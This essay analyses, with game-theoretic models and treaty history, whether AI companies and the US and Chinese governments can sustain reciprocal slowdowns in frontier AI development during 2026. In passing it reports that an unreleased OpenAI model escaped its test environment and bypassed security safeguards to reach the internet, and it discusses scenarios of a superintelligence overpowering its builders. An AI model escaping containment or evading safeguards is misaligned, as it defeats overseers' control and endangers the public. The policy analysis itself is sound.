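The events of 2026 allow a rough test of whether reciprocity had begun. If it had, some company or government would have slowed down on condition that its rivals did, the rivals would have followed, and one of them would have been ready to speed up again if another cheated.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the open letter that prompted IFP's study. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development, and wrote that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to help create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Such common knowledge resembles the shared expectation that Morrow thinks treaties create before a war,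 but the letter did not commit any company to anything.

OpenAI slowed down first. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI was responding to its own accident, so the pause was not reciprocation, although rivals could match it.

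*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) followed in September with a three-step plan. The first step is to host outside evaluators, which Anthropic committed to immediately. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would help, because competitors can't legally coordinate on some of this by themselves. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

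Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would match the commitment on evaluators. This is the clearest case of one developer following another, but OpenAI matched a means of verification, and neither company had set a pace for the other to keep.

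The matching may also have had little to do with fear of retaliation. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which rivals copy good practices because job candidates and customers reward them. Anthropic encourages this by asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Such pressure can quickly spread a practice that demands little of a company. It is less likely to stop a company from cheating when cheating would win the market, since the same customers might prefer the better model.

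Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company proposing the slowdown was winning the race, and questions whether the industry should police itself. A follower could reasonably suspect that a general slowdown would preserve the leader's position, but would have less reason to suspect this if the leader slowed down first.

On 29 September President Trump and six American AI companies agreed to a voluntary accord. Its subjects include internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." China is not a party to the accord.

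Anthropic later slowed down a little too, announcing on 30 November that it had put off pre-training its next model from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the work on security and alignment isn't ready, according to 凤凰网's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026). The company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities to safety. Amodei says that American frontier companies are usually only a few months apart, so six weeks could be a good part of any lead Anthropic has.

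The effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities is much smaller. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier", Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate as a delay of two to three days, which the forecasters think is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The forecasters expect a longer delay from the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model in capabilities research. If developers kept to such a wait throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law, it would come about two months later.

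*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared safety standards and future limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. The proposal did not include a matching delay. OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, but it did so because an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet. Both companies have now slowed down in some way and admitted that this has a downside for them, but neither appears to have made its delay conditional on the other's.

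### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have set up talks on AI but have not agreed to any limit. China's commerce ministry said they held a first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match closely, except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence". The governments expected to meet again in November, but as of early December neither seems to have announced what that meeting produced, or whether it took place.

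No limit exists yet, so neither side has anything to violate or reciprocate. The incident channel could still be useful later. If it let the governments clear up misunderstandings and cut the monthly chance of an honest dispute from 5% to 1%, the tolerable detection delay would rise from 6 to 11 months.

How much this matters depends on whether the United States can slow down enough by itself. Amodei thinks it has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on that point. Amodei also calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious,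 and then try hard to negotiate. Under his plan, if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This is close to tit-for-tat, starting with restraint, but no government has adopted it.

### Review dates and ways out

An agreement's own terms can create a last round. Take a pause with a fixed expiry date, after which both sides will certainly race, and suppose that violations take L months to discover. A violator gains T − C for L months and then loses C − R only until the expiry date. With the standard payoffs and N months left, cheating doesn't pay if

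2δ^L ≥ 1 + δ^N.

With δ = 0.95 and L = 6, that requires at least 15 months. The threat of retaliation therefore stops working more than a year before the agreement ends, and even earlier if each side expects the other to cheat in that last year.

A chance of renewal restores some of the missing future. Suppose that on the expiry date the parties will renew the agreement indefinitely with probability ρ, provided nobody has discovered a violation. The most tempting time to start cheating is L months before that date, and even then it doesn't pay if

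ρ ≥ (1−δ^L)/δ^L.

With a six-month detection delay, a 36% chance of renewal is enough to sustain restraint. With a one-year delay, the chance has to be at least 85%. A review date can therefore sustain restraint if inspections are quick and both sides think renewal is reasonably likely, but it becomes a last round if either side has clearly decided to leave.

Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers how such an agreement should end. Finke proposes a five-year compute limit, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the limit by two years or let it expire. Finke acknowledges that a fixed end date, though easy to verify, gives developers time to prepare for a race if they don't expect the limit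 to be renewed. The limits might then have to cover those preparations too, which would be harder to enforce.

Finke expects relaxation to come through a series of increases in the compute limit. This helps reciprocity because the parties can make each increase depend on compliance since the last one. A country caught cheating would then lose the increase it was about to receive, and the other could punish it without starting a race. The conditions have to be hard to manipulate, though. Companies would work to satisfy them on paper, and anyone who wanted the limit to stay could try to prevent them from being met. If incidents of harm counted against relaxation, for example, somebody could cause one deliberately.

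Under Finke's plan, the limit lapses unless the parties agree to keep it, so either great power can end it by refusing. A limit that continued until both decided to end it would have no built-in last round. But governments are less likely to sign an agreement they can't leave, and Finke argues that a state that feels trapped is more likely to cheat.

A right to withdraw with notice is the usual compromise. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was set to run for about 14 years and then continue unless a party gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause that allowed withdrawal after "extraordinary events". North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, changed its mind, and left in 2003, but many other parties still don't recognise the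 withdrawal. None of the eight cases Finke reviews has specific criteria for when its purpose is achieved and it should end.

Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawing from an AI agreement, which is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. The danger is that a country outside the agreement buys enough chips to catch up, and the members then need to leave in time to stay ahead. If no such country existed, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

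Between the members, four months' notice turns a hidden violation into an announced one, which gives the other side time to restart. Gan's examples assume that a restart takes one or two months, so four months would be enough if both sides stayed paused until the notice ran out. But each would know that the agreement was ending, and with a detection delay of more than four months, neither would expect to be caught cheating before it did. Inspections would have to become more frequent as soon as a party gave notice. The departing country might object to the extra inspections, so the parties would need to agree to them at the start.

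## Shared danger as a reason for restraint

For an army that uses gas, the main danger is the enemy's gas. Its own gas can hurt it too, as it did at Loos in 1915, when the wind blew chlorine back over British troops, but a successful attack harms the other side. A developer that wins an AI race may still be harmed by the system it has built, which might escape its control or cause some other catastrophe. If the danger is large enough and the developer believes in it, racing can be a mistake even against a rival that is not racing. The payoff from racing alone (T) is then lower than the payoff from mutual restraint (C), and the two sides are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

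### When cheating stops paying

A LessWrong post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, reduces the argument to one comparison. Suppose a mutual pause is worth 0, winning is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth −9. A developer that builds superintelligence while its rival pauses, with a chance p of catastrophe, can expect

(1−p) − 9p = 1 − 10p.

This is negative if p is above 10%. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, a 1% chance of catastrophe is enough to make it negative. The harm of losing the race doesn't matter here, because a developer can't lose to a rival that has paused. One commenter questioned the values, arguing that superintelligence might let the people who decide live almost forever, so they might accept a large risk to get it.

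The argument also works if catastrophe is no worse than losing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) assumes that the risk of catastrophe is at least 10% and that winning is worth at most 1.5. If cooperation is worth 1, and losing and catastrophe are both worth 0, a cheat's expected payoff is at most 1.35 (0.9 × 1.5) times its chance of winning. Cheating is then better than cooperating only if that chance is above 74%.

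Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained but prefers racing if the other races. The usual case for racing assumes that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. They argue that this assumption also gives states good reason to fear winning the race. A system that could overpower any army could also overpower the state that built it. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could use it to overpower their own country's institutions. A rival that believed in the decisive advantage might also go to war to stop another state from gaining it.

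Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs are 10 if both sides keep the limit (C), 2 for racing while the rival keeps it (T), 1 if both race (R) and 0 for keeping it while the rival races (S). (Their table fits their description only if the column player's payoff comes first.) If q is the chance that the rival keeps the limit, restraint is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1−q), so restraint is better when q is above 1/9, or about 11%. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

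That depends heavily on how far T is below C. If C = 3, T = 2.5 and the other two payoffs are unchanged, q has to be above 67%. Katzke and Futerman maintain that their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint, but each state would then need much better evidence about the other.

They also give an example in which a frightened state races anyway. The United States thinks that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control. So it builds, and would hold back only if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. Shared danger makes a state less tempted to cheat a rival that is keeping the limit, but does much less to reassure a state that expects its rival to cheat.

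### Racing ahead of safety

The danger is a fixed number in these examples, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model of September 2026 it depends on how fast the developers go. Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and their capability accumulates. Safety, which covers alignment research and society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

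There is no danger as long as the more capable firm's capability doesn't exceed the level of safety. Once it does, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This risk never falls as the leader gets further ahead of safety, and it may rise. A pause doesn't remove the risk immediately, because existing models stay dangerous until safety catches up.

A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β, which is smaller than α. Firms discount future profits at rate r. They can either race at full speed or pace, which means developing at speed g so that capability stays level with safety.

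Suppose the two firms are level with each other and with safety. If both race instead of pacing, each develops faster by 1−g. Its own extra speed adds (1−g)α to the growth rate of its profits, and its rival's takes away (1−g)β. The net gain from racing together is therefore

(1−g)(α−β).

If the danger is below this cutoff, both firms do better by racing. Fudenberg and Koh measure danger by an "effective hazard". This is the constant rate of disaster at which racing from the safety line would be worth as much as it is under the actual rate, which may rise.

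Now suppose the rival will race whatever happens. A firm that slows down gives up its own extra growth and gets nothing from its rival in return. It loses

(1−g)α.

If the danger is above this second cutoff, a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while on its own. Only the leader can reduce the danger by slowing down, because the risk depends on the more capable of the two firms.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
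|---|---|
| Below (1−g)(α−β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1−g)α | Pacing, but not a policy of racing in every situation |

In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9. Two level firms each earn 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.4, per unit of initial profit rate if both pace, and 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or 0.3448, if both race.

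Fudenberg and Koh then give one firm a lead of 0.1 and let it slow down until the other catches up. If the rival then joins it in pacing, the leader's payoff is about 0.370, compared with 0.3448 if it had never slowed down. If the rival keeps racing and the leader has to resume, the leader's payoff is only 0.3396. The leader's choice therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. Both firms would rather pace, but they will both race if each expects the other to.

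Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs because it lets pacing firms develop at closer to the speed of racing ones, so they have less to gain from breaking away. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a smaller danger is enough to sustain restraint.

The players in the model are firms maximising their profits, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A disaster costs the firms only their future profits, so they would have more reason to pace if they also cared about its victims. On the other hand, the model assumes that both firms know how dangerous AI is and agree about it.

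### Whether secrecy defeats restraint

Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where a firm's internal models stay hidden for a fixed lag L before the firm deploys them. A firm that breaks away has a lead of (1−g)L by the time its rival notices. At low danger, pacing can't last, however short the lag is. At intermediate danger, if the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, pacing lasts only if the lag is below a maximum. At high danger, pacing can last however long the lag is.

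The maximum lag is very sensitive to the danger. The figures below use the values of α, β, r and g from the example, with a hazard that stays constant once capability passes safety. For scale, a firm racing against a rival that stood still would double its profits every 0.35 units of time.

| Hazard above the safety line | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
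| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1 or more | Any |

With a constant hazard of 1, a firm gains nothing by racing even if its rival never finds out, because the payoff from racing while the rival holds back (T) has fallen to the payoff from mutual restraint (C). Secrecy therefore defeats restraint only at intermediate levels of danger. When danger is low, restraint fails even if everything is public, and when danger is high, a secret violation isn't worth committing. In the middle range, revealing internal progress sooner, for example through outside evaluators working inside the company, makes restraint easier to sustain.

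But mutual racing is also an equilibrium at every lag. High danger can protect an existing agreement against secret cheating, but it doesn't guarantee that the firms reach one.

This version of the model also assumes that a hidden AI system is harmless and useless until the firm deploys it. But OpenAI's unreleased models caused a serious incident in July 2026, and the risk of such incidents makes secret development less attractive than the model implies. A firm can also use a hidden system to speed up its research, which makes secret development more attractive.

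*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper, deals with trust. It begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In the paper's model, a firm that stops can't start again, so each firm would prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, both may race until disaster strikes, although each would have preferred that both stop.

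Each firm also suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, the firms may stop at once or race forever. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. More transparency can make things worse at intermediate trust, because faster detection means a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough. An inspection system that improves detection only a little might therefore encourage both firms to wait.

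### When the follower gambles

The rivals in most of these models are equals, but Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, examine a leader and a laggard, both of them states rather than firms. In their model, each state decides once whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause and prioritise safety. A state that pauses may still get there first, and does so safely, while a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

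Whether two rival states race or pause depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. Suppose a safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 0, and the more capable side is fairly sure to win. If the states are evenly matched, racing while the other pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Roussel and colleagues' formulas then imply that both states race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause if the other does, which is Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

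Unequal rivals can end up in what Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", where the leader pauses and the laggard races. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both paused, but the laggard could raise its own chance from 10% to 33% by racing while the leader pauses. If catastrophe carries a penalty of 2, the leader still prefers to pause because racing would endanger a likely victory, but the laggard races despite the risk. Gan's follower similarly advances in secret while the leader pauses. In both cases, the leader's restraint isn't reciprocated.

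Because the states choose only once, the model leaves out retaliation, detection and changes of mind. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and official acts such as President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so official concern can also decline. Roussel and colleagues themselves think there is currently little room for a moratorium.

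### Disagreeing about the danger

Gas was frightening in a way that both armies understood. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe on the scale these models assume, and the estimates differ enormously. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a condition that shows why this matters. Let A be the value of building artificial general intelligence first, B the value of coming second, and x the chance that a cautious country still comes first when its rival accelerates. Let c be the expected cost, which both countries bear, of the extra danger that acceleration brings. Accelerating against a cautious rival pays if

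(0.5−x)(A−B) > c.

With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, the left side is 2.4. If both governments estimate c at 4, mutual caution can last. But if one estimates it at 4 and the other at 1, the second will accelerate regardless of what the first does. The first, knowing this, accelerates too, because it will face the danger anyway and would rather come first. Restraint therefore depends on the estimate of the less worried government.

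Abraham and colleagues assume a shared assessment of the danger and list differing perceptions as a limitation. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) also concedes that the case for mutual restraint weakens if the parties discount the danger or believe they can control advanced AI. Differing perceptions seem to me a more serious problem than the choice between game-theoretic models. A government can't learn its rival's real estimate of the danger from public statements, because a state that wanted others to slow down would exaggerate its fears.

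A developer may also fear its rival's AI more than its own. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls the resulting extra reason to go first a "saviour premium". Suppose a safe AI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side, a catastrophe is worth −300 to each side, and deployment costs 10. If either side's AI has a 50% chance of being safe, going first is worth 50 − 150 − 10 = −110 and going second is worth −150, so going first is better by 40. If a developer thinks its own AI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's still only 50%, the advantage of going first doubles to 80. For such a developer, the advantage grows as the expected harm from a catastrophe increases.

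Tan's main argument is that shared danger deters nobody. Both sides suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it, so a developer faces the same harm whether it goes first or second, and that harm gives it no reason to hold back. Nuclear deterrence is different, because a state that holds back from a first strike can expect to avoid the war.

The algebra is right, but it leaves out the possibility that neither side deploys. In the example both would then get 0, which is far better than −110. Tan justifies the omission by assuming that the race is already under way and that the rival will keep accelerating. The result therefore gives little hope of restraint among developers who are sure their rivals won't stop, but it doesn't show that two developers who could check on each other couldn't wait. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that if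 the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them.

### Believing it too late

Developers might agree about the danger only after it has become hard to avoid. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, two evenly matched firms that are far beyond safety keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up growth while still being exposed to disaster. With the parameters used above and a constant hazard of 0.9, they stop being willing to wait once they are about 0.06 beyond the safety line, which they reach after racing for only 0.12 units of time. If the hazard instead keeps rising with distance beyond the line, as in the paper's example, waiting is still the better choice at 0.3. How early the point of no return comes therefore depends on how the danger grows, and developers are unlikely to know this in advance.

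A smaller accident might convince them in time. Tan predicts that such warning shots will fail, because the winner would still take everything. OpenAI's pause in August 2026, after one of its models escaped a test environment, is some evidence against this prediction, since it suggests that an accident can slow down the company that has it. It is much weaker evidence about whether an accident would slow down a rival, which might see an opportunity.

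### What rivals can do in peacetime

The United States and China can also support an agreement in ways that enemies at war mostly cannot. They trade with each other, their diplomats meet, and either could admit the other's inspectors without giving access to an enemy it is fighting.

Trade gives each side more to lose. In the first calculation of this kind, with T = 5, C = 3, R = 1 and δ = 0.95, restraint held with a detection delay of up to 13 months. If a violator also lost trade worth 1 a month after discovery, R would fall to 0 for that side and the tolerable delay would rise to 17 months. The other side would lose trade too, so the threat works only if that side is willing to accept the loss.

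Diplomacy could reduce the disagreement about danger. Abraham and colleagues want the two countries to share information until each knows that the other sees the same risk. The countries could run the same tests for dangerous capabilities on their own models and compare results, or investigate accidents together. Either step would make it harder for one government to dismiss the danger as the other's propaganda, though it wouldn't reveal what either privately believes.

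Katzke and Futerman's discussion of inspection draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that arms control is easiest when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and when the technology isn't integrated into the rest of the economy. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the very largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on its product. They acknowledge that this could change if better algorithms made such a project much smaller. Kaplan's disclosures about the compute behind Claude make that a real concern.

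War doesn't remove all of these tools. Under the 1929 convention on prisoners, diplomats from neutral states could visit camps and speak to prisoners in private, and the Red Cross sent its own delegates. Neutrals could also help stop a cycle of retaliation. In October 1942, after learning that British forces had tied up captured Germans, Germany began shackling British and Canadian prisoners. Britain and Canada responded by shackling German prisoners. Switzerland, which represented each side's interests in the other's territory, worked to end the dispute. Britain and Canada stopped in December, and Germany stopped about a year later.

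A neutral state could play a similar role in an AI agreement, for example by providing inspectors if neither government would accept the other's. But the Swiss could visit the camps because both sides had agreed to the visits before the war, and Germany and the Soviet Union had no such agreement.
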